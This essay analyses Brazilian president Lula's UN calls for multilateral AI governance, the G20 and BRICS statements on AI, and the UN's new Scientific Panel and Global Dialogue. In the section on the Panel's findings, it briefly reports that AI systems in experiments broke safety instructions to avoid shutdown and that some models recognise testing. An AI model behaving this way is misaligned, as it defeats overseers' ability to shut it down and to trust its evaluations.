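# Lula's 2025 call at the UN for multilateral AI governance

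## What Lula told the General Assembly about AI in 2024 and 2025

Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, the president of Brazil, opened the general debate of the United Nations General Assembly in New York on 23 September 2025. In one sentence of a roughly eighteen-minute speech, he said that Brazil wanted to reduce the risks of artificial intelligence by building multilateral governance. This means rules and institutions that states agree among themselves, rather than rules set by one state, by companies, or by mixed bodies of governments, firms and civil society. His speech to the Assembly a year earlier had six sentences on AI. They contain most of Brazil's argument, which is that a few companies in a few countries control the technology and that all states should share in governing it.

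The general debate is the annual September session in which heads of state and government address the Assembly, where all 193 member states sit. Despite its name, it is a series of speeches with no discussion afterwards, as Dickinson (2024) explains in *What to expect at the United Nations general debate*. A government that wants to answer a speech has to wait for the right of reply at the end of the day. By custom, Brazil has spoken first among the member states since at least 1955, because in the early years no other country wanted to and Brazil stepped in several times. The United States, as host, goes second. A speech there decides nothing, but it shows what a government most wants the others to hear.

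Lula gave his 2025 speech during a dispute with Washington. Donald Trump's administration had responded to the trial of former president Jair Bolsonaro by putting a 50% tariff on many Brazilian goods and sanctioning Alexandre de Moraes, the Supreme Court judge who presided over the trial. The court had just sentenced Bolsonaro to 27 years in prison for plotting a coup after he lost the 2022 election. Araujo (2025) reported in *Lula tells UN that attacks on Brazil's institutions are unacceptable* that the United States sanctioned Moraes's wife and revoked the visas of six senior Brazilian officials the day before Lula spoke. Lula did not name Trump, but he called the measures arbitrary and said that nothing justified them.

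AI was a very small part of the speech. The UN News summary, *'Our democracy is non-negotiable', President Lula of Brazil tells General Assembly*, leaves it out. The Brazilian think tank CEBRI's comparison of three leaders' speeches, *Discursos do Brasil, Estados Unidos e China na Assembleia Geral* (2025), lists AI as the last of three points under digital governance.

### The sentence of 2025

The official Portuguese text on the UN's site is Lula da Silva's *Discurso do presidente Lula na abertura do Debate Geral* (2025). The sentence on AI governance begins "Para mitigar os riscos da inteligência artificial, apostamos na construção de uma governança multilateral" and ends "em linha com o Pacto Digital Global aprovado neste plenário no ano passado". Lula says here that Brazil, wanting to make AI less risky, is betting on the construction of multilateral governance. He describes this as "in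 line with" the Global Digital Compact, which the Assembly had approved in the same hall a year earlier.

The verb matters a little. *Apostar em* means to bet on something, or to put one's hopes in it. The live interpreter chose "we are committed to", which is firmer, and English-language accounts speak of a commitment. Rev's *Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva Speaks at U.N.*, a transcript of the interpretation, also has the Assembly approving a "global digital contact". Elsewhere in it Lula laments the consolidation of an "international order", where the Portuguese has *desordem*, disorder. (UN News printed the same slip.)

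The *Global Digital Compact* is an agreement on digital technology that UN member states adopted on 22 September 2024 as an annex to the Pact for the Future, a broader declaration on international cooperation. It is not legally binding. Four of its five objectives concern digital divides, the digital economy, a safe and rights-respecting online space, and data; the fifth is to strengthen the international governance of AI. Through the Compact, the Assembly also decided to create an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which would assess evidence, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a recurring meeting of states and other participants. The Assembly formally set them up on 26 August 2025, four weeks before Lula's speech, in a resolution on their terms of reference (UN General Assembly, 2025).

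Lula's sentence on AI came after a passage on internet regulation and just before he turned to Latin America. He said that a democracy also shows its worth in how it protects families and children. Digital platforms could bring people closer together, he said, but they had been used to spread intolerance, misogyny, xenophobia and disinformation. He argued that regulating them meant treating what is already illegal offline the same way online, and that this did not restrict free expression. He was proud to have enacted a law the week before to protect children and adolescents online, and he mentioned two bills his government had sent to Congress, one to promote competition in digital markets and one to encourage sustainable data centres. These measures were all national legislation, and AI was the only item for which he looked to an international solution.

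Lula did not say what the solution would consist of. He mentioned neither the Scientific Panel nor the Global Dialogue, and he proposed no AI institution of his own. He also did not criticise the control of AI by a few companies, as he had at the summit of the BRICS group of emerging economies in July 2025 and would again in 2026. At the same general debate, António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, welcomed both new bodies and warned that control of AI was concentrated in a few hands, according to an AI-generated summary of the day, Digital Watch's *The 80th session of the UN General Assembly (UNGA 80)*. China's premier, Li Qiang, also used the debate to promote a plan for an international organisation for AI cooperation, as CEBRI noted.

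Lula's climate proposal was more specific than his sentence on AI, which named neither a parent body nor a task. He asked for a climate council linked to the General Assembly, with the strength and legitimacy to monitor what states have promised, and he presented it as a step towards a wider reform of the UN that would include a larger Security Council.

Some of that difference probably has an innocent explanation. States already submit national emissions targets, which a climate council could monitor, and Brazil was about to host the COP30 climate conference. No comparable worldwide set of state pledges exists for AI, and the two new UN bodies had not yet met. Still, Lula could have named them in half a sentence. His phrase "in line with" the Compact leaves listeners to infer that he had them in mind, if he did.

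### The six sentences of 2024

Lula made his fuller argument on 24 September 2024, beginning with sovereignty. He said it includes the right to make laws, settle disputes and enforce rules within one's territory, including the digital environment (Lula da Silva, *Speech by President Lula at the opening*, 2024, government's English text). He wanted a state that corporations and digital platforms could not intimidate. In AI, he saw "the consolidation of asymmetries that lead to a true oligopoly of knowledge". (An oligopoly is a market with only a few sellers.) He said an unprecedented concentration was under way in the hands of a small number of people and companies, based in an even smaller number of countries.

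Lula contrasted this with the AI that Brazil would like to have. It would be "emancipatory", strengthen cultural diversity and reflect the Global South, meaning the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Caribbean as a political group. In the Portuguese original, the United Nations' *Discurso de abertura da 79ª Assembleia Geral da ONU* (2024), he used the more colloquial phrase "a cara do Sul Global", the face of the Global South. The AI would also respect human rights, protect personal data and promote the integrity of information. Above all, it would be a tool for peace and not for war. He then called for intergovernmental governance of AI, "in which all States have a seat".

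In 2024 Lula was lukewarm about the Global Digital Compact, which he would cite a year later. Two days before his Assembly speech, at the Summit of the Future, where states adopted the Compact, he called it a "ponto de partida" (starting point) for a digital governance that would reduce the asymmetries of a data-based economy and soften the impact of AI. The prepared text, which the news site Congresso em Foco printed in *Em discurso em Nova York, Lula cobra mais ousadia* (2024), also includes a complaint that most international bodies lack the authority and means to enforce their decisions. He overran his five minutes, and the organisers cut his microphone mid-sentence as he discussed the under-representation of the Global South. In the Assembly speech he described the Pact for the Future, which includes the Compact, as limited in scope.

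AI does not seem to have been high on Brazil's list in those negotiations either. The foreign ministry said that Brazil had sought ambitious commitments on sustainable development, poverty and the reform of global governance, but did not list AI among them. By 2025, Lula was invoking the text without reservation, though he had earlier treated it as a first step.

### Does concentration give every state a claim to a seat?

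Lula put the diagnosis first and the demand last, with little in between. Written out in full, the argument needs something like this:

1. A few companies, based in a few countries, control AI, and the concentration is increasing.
2. What those companies build affects people in every country.
3. People whom a technology affects should have a say in the rules for it.
4. States are the right bodies to exercise that say on their people's behalf.
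5. So every state should have a seat where the rules are made.

The 2024 passage contains only the first and last steps. Lula outlined the second and third in a November 2023 speech, which O Jacaré (2023) quoted, when he said that developing countries would feel the impact of AI on their jobs "sem participar da sua regulação" (without taking part in its regulation). He took the fourth for granted.

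The argument that every state should help govern AI depends on its second and third premises, because concentration alone does not justify it. A single Dutch company makes the machines that print the most advanced computer chips, yet hardly anyone infers that all 193 UN members should help govern chip printing. The usual remedies for a concentrated industry are competition law or a rival producer, and Lula's 2025 bill on digital markets is a remedy of this kind. Civil aviation is also concentrated, with two manufacturers building most of the world's large airliners. Nearly every state belongs to the International Civil Aviation Organization because aircraft land nearly everywhere, and that reason would still hold if there were fifty manufacturers.

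The concentration of AI development helps explain why the affected countries have few other ways to be heard. A government can regulate AI developers based in its own country, but a government without any can only regulate how people use AI on its territory. Lula claimed that power in the same speech when he spoke of sovereignty. It is more useful to Brazil, a market of over 200 million people that companies would not lightly give up, than to a small state that they could ignore. Some effects, such as those of another country's military use of AI, are beyond the reach of any national law. The case for a seat therefore looks strongest for small states and for harms that cross borders, and it is a bit weaker for Brazil itself than the speech implies.

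A 2024 UN report found that 118 countries were party to none of the significant international AI governance initiatives of recent years, according to a news article that Longterm Wiki reproduces. This is better evidence of exclusion than market concentration because it directly concerns who makes the rules, whereas a company's market share bears on the conclusion only through the other premises.

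Critics should focus on the fourth premise. One seat per state gives Tuvalu the same weight as India, though AI affects vastly more people in India. It also leaves decisions to governments, some of which use AI to watch their own citizens. Lula would probably answer that the UN is the universal forum and that no other body is nearly as legitimate. But he also told the Assembly that the UN was "increasingly weakened and paralyzed", and he took the difficult approval of the Pact as a sign that states were losing the ability to negotiate. An AI body with 193 seats would have the same problem, so even if a state's claim to a seat is entirely just, the seat may not be worth much.

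A seat in a UN forum on AI would not directly change who owns the technology. In the same speech, Lula asked for developing countries to participate more in running the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, where a seat gives more direct influence over resources because the institutions hold money and their boards decide on lending it. A UN forum on AI would hold no chips, models or data. Its members could try to agree on rules that oblige the owners to share or to pay, but the countries where the companies are based would have to accept and enforce those rules.

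The Compact gives an idea of how much they have accepted so far. According to the United Nations text, countries and people will not get a fair part in digital business without action against "existing concentrations of technological capacity and market power". This is close to Lula's own complaint, but the measures in the text are milder. The states promise to work for a fair distribution of benefits and for the transfer of technology "on mutually agreed terms", so an owner can refuse to transfer it. They also promise to develop and maintain open AI models. For a country with no developer of its own, this might well be worth more than a vote, since its engineers could run and adapt the models. Lula did not mention open models in his passage on AI. His complaint about an "oligopoly of knowledge" concerned ownership as well as rule-making, but the remedy he named deals with rule-making.

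### Who takes part, what the institution may do, which risks it covers

Readers can compare proposals for governing AI, even ones as brief as these, by asking who takes part, what the institution may do, and which risks it covers.

In his 2024 speech, Lula clearly called for intergovernmental AI governance in which all states take part, and he did not state a role for companies or civil society. His 2025 speech is less clear about who would participate. "Multilateral" again suggests states, but the Compact describes its own cooperation as multi-stakeholder, with companies, civil society, academics and technical experts working alongside governments, and the UN General Assembly opened the Global Dialogue to "all relevant stakeholders". The two ideas are compatible if governments decide and the others advise, but Lula did not say whether he meant that.

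Lula did not specify in either speech what powers the institution would have. In 2024 he left open whether a seat would come with a vote on binding rules, a right to inspect companies, or only a turn to speak. His 2025 reference to the Compact suggests more limited powers, because the two bodies it provides for assess evidence and hold discussions.

In 2024 Lula named concentration as a risk and implied others: the loss of cultural diversity, abuses of human rights and personal data, disinformation, and war. In 2025 he referred to "os riscos" (the risks) without listing any, though he did so after the passage on platforms, which suggests he meant harm to children and disinformation. He did not mention in either speech that people might lose control of advanced AI systems, or that someone might use AI to make biological weapons. Trump, who spoke next in 2025, did bring up biological weapons.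 According to Digital Watch, he promised an AI verification system to enforce the treaty that bans them. Lula linked governance to the Compact but did not mention that it applies only to the non-military domain. Governance in line with it would therefore not cover the use of AI in war, which had been his first concern in 2024.

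## What Brazil obtained on AI in the G20 and BRICS

Brazil had two good opportunities to get other governments to agree to ideas similar to those in Lula's General Assembly speech, because it chaired the G20 in 2024 and BRICS in 2025. The G20 consists of 19 large economies, the European Union and the African Union. BRICS began with Brazil, Russia, India and China; South Africa joined soon afterwards, and by mid-2025 the group had eleven members. The chair sets the agenda and leads the drafting, but both groups decide by consensus, so any member can block a phrase.

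### The G20's paragraphs on AI

The G20's digital ministers met first, in the Brazilian city of Maceió. In their declaration of 13 September 2024, they promised AI policies that were "risk-based and human-centric, development-oriented, innovation-friendly". Few governments would object to these terms. The ministers also expressed concern that AI could widen digital divides within and between countries. To counter this, they called for training, joint research and "voluntary technology transfer and knowledge sharing, on mutually agreed terms". The Global Digital Compact, which the UN adopted nine days later, has a similar condition on technology transfer.

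Brazil brought its own documents to Maceió, including a toolkit for assessing a country's readiness for AI. The ministers recorded only that the Brazilian presidency had "presented" the toolkit, which probably means that the other members did not negotiate or endorse it. They acknowledged two UN General Assembly resolutions on AI, one sponsored by the United States and one by China. They also looked forward to a report from the Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, but did not give the UN any task.

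The G20 leaders met in Rio de Janeiro on 18 and 19 November 2024. Their declaration devotes three of its 85 paragraphs to AI and mentions it briefly in two more. The three paragraphs are in the chapter on reforming global governance, after those on the UN, the international financial institutions and trade. That placement suited Brazil because Lula treats AI as a question of who makes the rules.

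The wording was less favorable to Brazil. The leaders listed about a dozen matters that "must be addressed", from human rights and bias to safety and human oversight, without saying who should address them. They said they would seek "a pro-innovation regulatory/governance approach to AI" that limits risks while letting countries benefit. The slash between "regulatory" and "governance" looks like a compromise between governments that wanted regulation and others that would accept only something softer.

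On inequality, the leaders wanted countries to share the benefits of AI equitably and called for helping developing countries build skills and capacity. They asked companies to consult their workers when introducing digital technologies. They also wanted a "global engagement" on copyright and the effects of AI on copyright holders, which commits governments to a discussion. They said discussions of international governance should include "the voices of developed and developing countries", which is less than the seat for every state that Lula had asked for.

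The leaders recognised "the role of the United Nations, alongside other existing fora", in promoting cooperation on AI. Under this wording, the UN is one of several venues, and its role is to encourage cooperation, not to govern. The others at the time included the OECD, the G7 and the AI summit series Britain started in 2023. Developing countries have far less weight in these than in the General Assembly.

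The G20, which included the United States, then under Joe Biden, accepted language on risks, shared benefits and capacity building. It did not agree to put the UN first or to oblige anyone to share technology. The three AI paragraphs also do not mention the concentration of AI in a few companies, which Lula had called an "oligopoly of knowledge" in New York two months earlier. Washington may not be responsible for all of these omissions, since the European Union, Japan and China also had companies and rules of their own to protect, and the finished text does not show which delegation insisted on what.

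### The BRICS statement of July 2025

Lula began pressing the subject in BRICS before the G20 leaders met. At the BRICS summit of October 2024, he warned against "apartheids" in the development of AI, which was becoming a "privilégio de poucos" (privilege of the few). He asked for multilateral frameworks in which governments would have the prevailing voice, according to Congresso em Foco's *Em cúpula dos Brics, Lula cobra países ricos por mudanças climáticas*. In February 2025, he told the sherpas, the officials who prepare the summits, that BRICS should put fair AI governance under the UN back at the centre of debate, Brasil de Fato reported. AI was the fifth priority in the *Speech by President Lula at the opening of the first meeting* of the sherpas.

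China responded well to Lula's plan for a leaders' declaration on AI. The day after he announced it, the foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian told Brasil de Fato that AI was a common wealth of humanity and must not become a tool for maintaining hegemony.

The BRICS leaders adopted their Statement on the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence in Rio on 6 July. Lula told them that AI must not be reserved for "a handful of countries" or become a "tool of manipulation in the hands of millionaires", according to the official English version in D'Auria's *Artificial intelligence must not be a privilege for the few*. The Portuguese word was *bilionários*, billionaires, as Lima (2025) reported in the newspaper *Correio Braziliense*. Lula also said that progress was impossible without the private sector and civil society, whereas the previous October he had stressed only governments.

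In the statement, the BRICS leaders called for global AI governance "with the United Nations at its core". They wanted to avoid fragmented and duplicated efforts "at all costs" and to give developing countries a meaningful part in decisions under UN initiatives. They saw "complementary roles" for regional and multi-stakeholder frameworks. The statement gives the UN a clearly larger role than the G20 text, which treated it as one forum among others.

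The leaders were at least as firm about sovereignty. They said global governance of AI must "operate under national regulatory frameworks and the UN Charter", and that every country has the right to set its own rules within its jurisdiction. By contrast, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties bars a state from using its domestic law as an excuse for breaking a treaty it has joined. If global rules on AI have to fit under each country's laws, a government can avoid a rule it dislikes by legislating against it.

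The leaders also said it was important to avoid "regulatory fragmentation", a goal that is hard to reconcile with eleven or 193 separate sets of rules. They asked for common technical standards, which could make different national laws more compatible, but did not say what should happen when those laws conflict.

The BRICS leaders encouraged open-source development so that researchers in more countries could build on AI systems and inspect them for faults. They also wanted open foundation models, meaning large general-purpose models that others can adapt, that use computing resources efficiently. The state news agency's report, Cardoso's *BRICS calls for open source for technology in a statement on AI* (2025), opened with this point. But the leaders encouraged open source "in line with national policies and priorities", and no government promised to release a model or pay for one.

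The leaders declared that all countries have the right to benefit from AI, develop it and use it. They called for easier access to the technology and its "critical components", which presumably include the advanced chips that the United States was restricting, and for fewer obstacles to finance. They mentioned that multilateral development banks could help with infrastructure, but they named no sum and set up no fund.

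**Data and payment for training material.** The statement goes furthest beyond the G20 text on copyright. The leaders wanted protection against AI's unauthorised use of copyrighted work, to prevent "exploitative data extraction" and allow for "fair remuneration mechanisms". BRICS's *Rio de Janeiro Declaration* (2025), the summit's general text, explicitly links this payment to AI training and adds that it should respect the needs of developing countries. That qualification matters because a start-up in Nairobi or Recife that trains a model would owe money too. The leaders did not specify who would collect the payments or at what rate.

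The BRICS leaders wanted AI governance to be based on the protection of personal data, and they referred to the right to privacy. In their general declaration, they also called for respect for "national data sovereignty" and for cross-border data flows that countries have agreed on. The G20 leaders had instead reaffirmed "data free flow with trust", a phrase Japan introduced to the group in 2019. Both groups accept cross-border data flows under some conditions, but the G20 starts from free movement and BRICS from state consent.

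### The two texts side by side

| | G20 leaders, November 2024 | BRICS leaders, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Developed and developing countries, in the UN and other forums | All states, mainly through the UN; governments lead, while companies, civil society and academics contribute |
| What the institution may do | Promote cooperation and further discussion | Governance through the UN, with no powers specified; support for the planned Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue |
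| Which risks it covers | Bias, privacy, safety, disinformation, effects on workers, digital divides | Mostly the same, plus dependence on foreign technology, loss of cultural heritage, environmental damage and criminal misuse |

Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Russia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa took part in both negotiations. The language on the UN was therefore probably firmer in 2025 largely because the United States, the Europeans and Japan were absent. Brazil got closer to its own position in BRICS, where fewer of the countries it wanted to persuade were present.

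Neither text contains a legally binding duty or a means of enforcement. In *The Rio Summit's Solid Decision-Making Performance* (2024), Kirton and Warren of the G20 Research Group counted 174 "politically binding" commitments in the whole G20 declaration, down from 242 the year before. A government that breaks such a commitment may damage its reputation, but it cannot be taken to court for doing so. The BRICS leaders called their provisions "guidelines" and said they were open to revising them.

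Both groups supported human oversight of AI, and the BRICS leaders wanted humans to have "ultimate authority". Neither group addressed the possibility that people might lose control of an advanced system. They did not ask developers to test for it, and they set no capability threshold above which a model would need special precautions.

The BRICS leaders included a paragraph on artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can match people across most intellectual work. They called for prudence, ethical research and responsible deployment. They warned that AGI "concentrated in the hands of a few actors" could increase inequality and create new forms of technological dependence. This extends Lula's worry about concentration to a more powerful technology. Spreading AGI among more countries would ease that worry, but it would not make the systems controllable and might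 make them harder to supervise.

The G20 leaders did not mention military use in their AI paragraphs, and the BRICS leaders wrote that their guidelines "strictly refer to the use of AI in the non-military domain". Lula had wanted AI to be a tool for peace and not for war. But BRICS was never likely to agree to ban or limit military AI, because Russia was fighting in Ukraine and China was modernising its armed forces.

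### Is BRICS a credible champion of inclusive governance?

Chatham House's *The Rio summit showed that BRICS is less anti-Western* (2025) describes BRICS as "designed to suit autocracies" and built on limited commitments, and adds that China and Russia use it to promote an alternative world order. If so, BRICS is an odd forum in which to demand that everyone have a say. Some parts of this criticism are stronger than others.

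Eleven governments negotiated the AI statement, and three partner countries, Malaysia, Bolivia and Cuba, endorsed it, as D'Auria reported. BRICS members have almost half of the world's population, by Lula's figures, but most of the world's states had no part in the drafting. Luiza Lobato, a professor at the Pontifical Catholic University of Rio de Janeiro, argues in BRICS Policy Center's *BRICS Summit Declaration Includes AI as a Global Priority* that the statement nevertheless reinforces multilateralism through the UN. This is a good defense, because the leaders referred the job of governing AI to the UN, which has 193 members, instead of claiming it for BRICS. They also invited other developing countries to help improve the guidelines.

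BRICS is still not a neutral messenger, because its leaders said they would seek a common position and promote their approach in other international forums. Cardoso reported that they were thinking particularly of talks with the richest countries. The members would first have to agree on more than general principles. In November 2024, World Politics Review's *BRICS Wants to Shape Global AI Governance, Too* had already tied the group's future influence on AI governance to aligning its members' approaches.

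China's membership in BRICS is more awkward. Trivium China's *BRICS statement on global AI governance mirrors China's initiative* (2025) presents the Rio text as an echo of China's own proposals. China had indeed been calling for equal rights to develop AI and a leading role for the UN since 2023. Open-source development also suits it commercially, because Chinese companies such as DeepSeek gain users abroad by giving away strong models. When Lula complained that AI was the privilege of "a handful of countries", China was both one of those countries and a participant, and the statement names no country.

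China did not necessarily write Brazil's policy. Lula had asked for intergovernmental governance at the UN in 2024, and the AI bill that Brazil's Senate passed that December already included payment for creators. He also has his own reasons for defending sovereignty. In his *Discurso do presidente Lula na Cúpula Virtual do BRICS* (2025), given online on 8 September, he called digital governance a central gap in the multilateral system. He said that without democratic governance, projects of domination by a few companies from some countries would continue, and that without digital sovereignty, the BRICS countries would be open to foreign manipulation. He rejected technological isolation and wanted countries to cooperate from independent, regulated national digital ecosystems. Any arrangement without China would also fail to cover one of the two leading AI powers.

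The objection about free speech is the hardest to answer. Carla Rodrigues, Jaqueline Pigatto and Natasha Nóvoa of the research organisation Data Privacy Brasil compared the statement with one from the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of 42 governments that promotes rights on the internet. In *Artificial Intelligence in Focus* (2025), Rodrigues, Pigatto and Nóvoa found that the coalition put human rights and free expression at the centre, while BRICS gave priority to digital sovereignty and to its members' political and economic power. The wording of the two texts from Rio bears them out. The G20 leaders included human rights in their main paragraph on AI. In the BRICS statement there is a reference to "fundamental rights", but the phrases "human rights" and "freedom of expression" do not occur. (The BRICS leaders did reaffirm human rights elsewhere in their general declaration.)

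The BRICS leaders warned that AI-generated fakes could lead to "incitement of social unrest" and undermine trust in public institutions. They proposed tools to flag false content quickly, along with media education and regulation. There is an obvious case for such measures in Brazil, where rioters stormed Congress in January 2023 after months of false claims about the election. But China and Iran jail people for criticising the government, and officials there could use the same words to justify censorship. In their general declaration, the leaders also encouraged joint work on the security of "national segments of Internet", under national laws on internet use.

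Referring AI to the UN would not solve this problem. The governments that censor are also UN members, and rules that operate under national law would not restrict their censorship. A stronger role for civil society might help a little, because outside groups could at least object in public. Brazil took a step towards this as chair, when a council of civil society organisations presented a report to a BRICS summit for the first time.

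Rodrigues and colleagues also noticed that BRICS had not explained how its UN-centred governance would work in practice. The BRICS foreign ministers do not seem to have settled this at their late-September meeting in New York, which India chaired. SAnews' *BRICS calls for inclusive global AI governance* reports that they wanted AI "for good and for all", with due regard for national policies and sovereignty. The quoted phrase also appears in both G20 texts.

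## The UN's Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue on AI

The BRICS leaders wanted the UN at the centre of AI governance but did not say what it should do. On 26 August 2025, the General Assembly adopted a resolution without a vote that gave the UN a modest role through the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. Neither body can make rules or require anyone to follow them.

### How the two bodies work

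The Scientific Panel has 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, not as government representatives. The Secretary-General issues an open call for candidates and recommends 40 people, whom the UN General Assembly appoints. The Assembly's rules require the list to balance regions, genders and disciplines and to give "due consideration" to people whom governments nominate. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation. Employees of AI companies can serve, but UN employees cannot. Every candidate must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest.

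The Panel's members review existing research and publish one report a year, plus shorter briefs on particular topics when they see a need. The report has to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the Panel may tell governments that a safeguard does not work, but not which law to pass. The resolution gives the Panel no right to test companies' models or demand their data, and it excludes military AI from the work of both the Panel and the Dialogue.

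Governments and other participants meet in the Global Dialogue for up to two days a year, alternately in Geneva and New York, alongside an existing UN conference. The president of the Assembly appoints two co-chairs for each session, one from a developed and one from a developing country. The co-chairs choose the main topics and afterwards write their own summary of the discussion, which carries much less weight than a text that states have negotiated.

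The co-chairs of the second session, in 2027, are to consult governments and seek agreement on "common understandings on priority areas" for AI governance, which will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact. During its own session that opens in September 2027, the General Assembly may decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue. Neither has a significant budget of its own. The secretariat has to work within existing UN resources, and the Assembly asked states, companies and foundations for voluntary contributions.

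### The launch, and the vote on the Panel

The Dialogue formally launched in New York on 25 September 2025, two days after Lula's speech. Brazil's deputy ambassador to the UN, Norberto Moretti, spoke at the launch, and Brazil's Ministério das Relações Exteriores published his statement. He recalled that the BRICS leaders wanted the UN at the core of AI governance and called this "a belief now made reality through the Global Dialogue". This description is generous, since the Dialogue is a two-day annual meeting. Brazil did not ask for the Dialogue to have any decision-making power. Moretti also invited all member states to endorse the BRICS statement, warned against "new forms of structural dependency" and asked for "innovative voluntary financing options" to help developing countries build skills and infrastructure.

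More than 2,600 people applied for the Panel, according to the United Nations. On 12 February 2026, the Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the 40 people recommended by Secretary-General António Guterres. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote. Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to its Russian member, who it said helped to manage a large state-owned bank. The Republic reported that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour.

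One of the panel's 40 members is Teresa Ludermir, a Brazilian professor of artificial intelligence. The members come from 37 countries, with two each from the United States, China and Germany. The co-chairs are the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa.

The vote took place only because the United States requested one. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* quotes the American delegate, who expressed a "strong objection" to the Panel "with sovereignty in mind". She called both bodies "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said the UN should keep to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not "attempt to regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition.

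Six months earlier the United States had let the resolution pass by consensus, though it could have demanded a vote. Its delegate did so that same morning on a routine text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, and cast the only vote against that text, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

The American complaint misdescribes the Panel, which cannot regulate anything because it may not even recommend a policy. The complaint makes more sense as a worry about what might come later. A government that expects shared findings to lead to shared rules has a reason to object at the findings stage, and Guterres's proposals in November 2026 suggest that the worry had some basis. The delegate also appealed to sovereignty, the same principle Lula uses to argue that Brazil should have a say in how the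 world governs AI. The United States uses it to reject any international say over American technology.

China supported the Panel and asked it to make capacity-building (help for countries that lack skills and infrastructure) a "core issue". It has also been building its own organisation. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with its headquarters in Shanghai, according to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. A month earlier, 34 countries had joined the United States in a statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI. Both powers are thus gathering partners outside the UN, though China says the UN should lead and the United States disagrees.

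### What the Panel found

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July, less than five months after the vote. A comprehensive report is due in 2027.

Lula had complained that a few companies in even fewer countries control AI, and the Panel reported figures on this concentration. The United States has 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China has 15%, and all other countries together have 10%. In 2025, American institutions produced 59 notable AI models, Chinese institutions 35, and the rest of the world 13. Private companies produced 91% of notable models, so they make many of the decisions about safeguards and when a model is ready for release.

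These figures slightly qualify Lula's usual description of the divide as one between rich and poor countries. That description is accurate for how much people use AI, but in developing the leading models, the gap is between two countries and all others, including Germany and Japan as well as Brazil. The Panel found that most governments in advanced economies also lack the technical staff to keep up.

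On safety, the Panel went well beyond Lula's speeches and the G20 and BRICS texts. It reported that the world lacks reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems. In laboratory experiments, AI systems have broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Some models can recognise when they are being tested, so a good result may not predict how they behave in use. Companies largely design the safety tests for their own products, and government experts mostly see the data that developers choose to share.

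The Panel was also more cautious than the BRICS leaders about open models. A country that downloads an open model can keep sensitive data within its borders, and the developer cannot cut off its access. But users can also remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot detect or prevent this. Governments cannot have the independence without the risk, because both result from the developer's lack of control over downloaded copies.

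The Panel found that researchers cannot yet say whether AI's gains on individual tasks will add up to growth in the whole economy. Employment of young American workers in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by about 15% relative to others, but Danish data show almost no effect on jobs or wages. It is also unclear how much AI raises the risk of a deliberately caused pandemic. The Panel found only thin evidence on whether existing AI rules and codes work in practice, so it may not be able to identify the right ones soon.

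### The Geneva session

Ressa and Bengio presented the report at the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports that delegations from 163 countries attended, along with more than 60 ministers and over 1,000 organisations. Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in any discussion on AI. If he is right, the two-day meeting did more to include developing countries than the G7 or the AI summits had done in years.

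The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty. Data Privacy Brasil, a Brazilian civil society group, announced that it would take part with priorities it had agreed with other groups from the Global South.

Estonia's ambassador Rein Tammsaar, one of the co-chairs, had hoped that Geneva would "spark AI's San Francisco moment", according to the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. Governments signed the UN Charter, a binding treaty, in San Francisco in 1945, whereas the Geneva meeting ended with a co-chairs' summary. In it, Tammsaar and Egriselda López of El Salvador "observed four areas of emerging convergence", according to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Two of the four seem unlikely to draw strong objections from any delegation. One is that AI holds promise for development if countries weigh its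 opportunities against its risks, and the other is that gaps in computing power, data and skills determine who can develop and govern it.

The consultations before the meeting drew over 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, as Tanner and colleagues note, while most other groups put safety first. Brazil's statement at the launch fits this pattern, since it stressed financing, access and dependency. A forum where governments make the final decisions, as Lula wanted, might therefore spend more time on sharing AI and less on controlling it.

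### Too slow, and too weak?

States agreed to create the Panel and the Dialogue in September 2024, and the Dialogue first met 21 months later. The Panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, the tasks would have become eight to nearly forty times as long over those 21 months.

Diplomacy took most of that time. Governments took eleven months to agree on the terms of reference and almost six more to fill the seats, whereas the scientists wrote their report in under five. They can also publish briefs between annual reports, and in November 2026 they issued one on capacity-building. The UN can therefore probably keep its evidence fairly current, but no working method for the Panel will speed up agreement among 193 governments.

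Neither the Scientific Panel nor the Global Dialogue can compel a state or a company to do anything. Supporters can fairly reply that the two bodies could not have been created otherwise. An institution with inspectors would not have passed by consensus in 2025, when the United States was unhappy even with a panel that writes reports.

They can add that shared evidence has led to rules before. The UN's climate panel published its first assessment in 1990, and governments adopted a climate treaty two years later. But global carbon dioxide emissions have since risen by more than half, so the precedent is only partly encouraging. This reply is also in tension with the Panel's own findings. The Panel describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments need evidence to act, but may be too late by the time they have it. If the Panel is right, collecting evidence now and writing the rules afterwards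 is not enough.

The UN's lack of leverage seems the most serious of the objections. Three-quarters of the computing power the Panel counted is in a country whose government rejects the whole exercise. The UN's universal membership does not help much, since a statement by 192 states does not bind the one that stays out. Ressa told UN News (2026) that no country could deal with AI alone and that the UN was the body that could, but she asked, "will its Member States move?"

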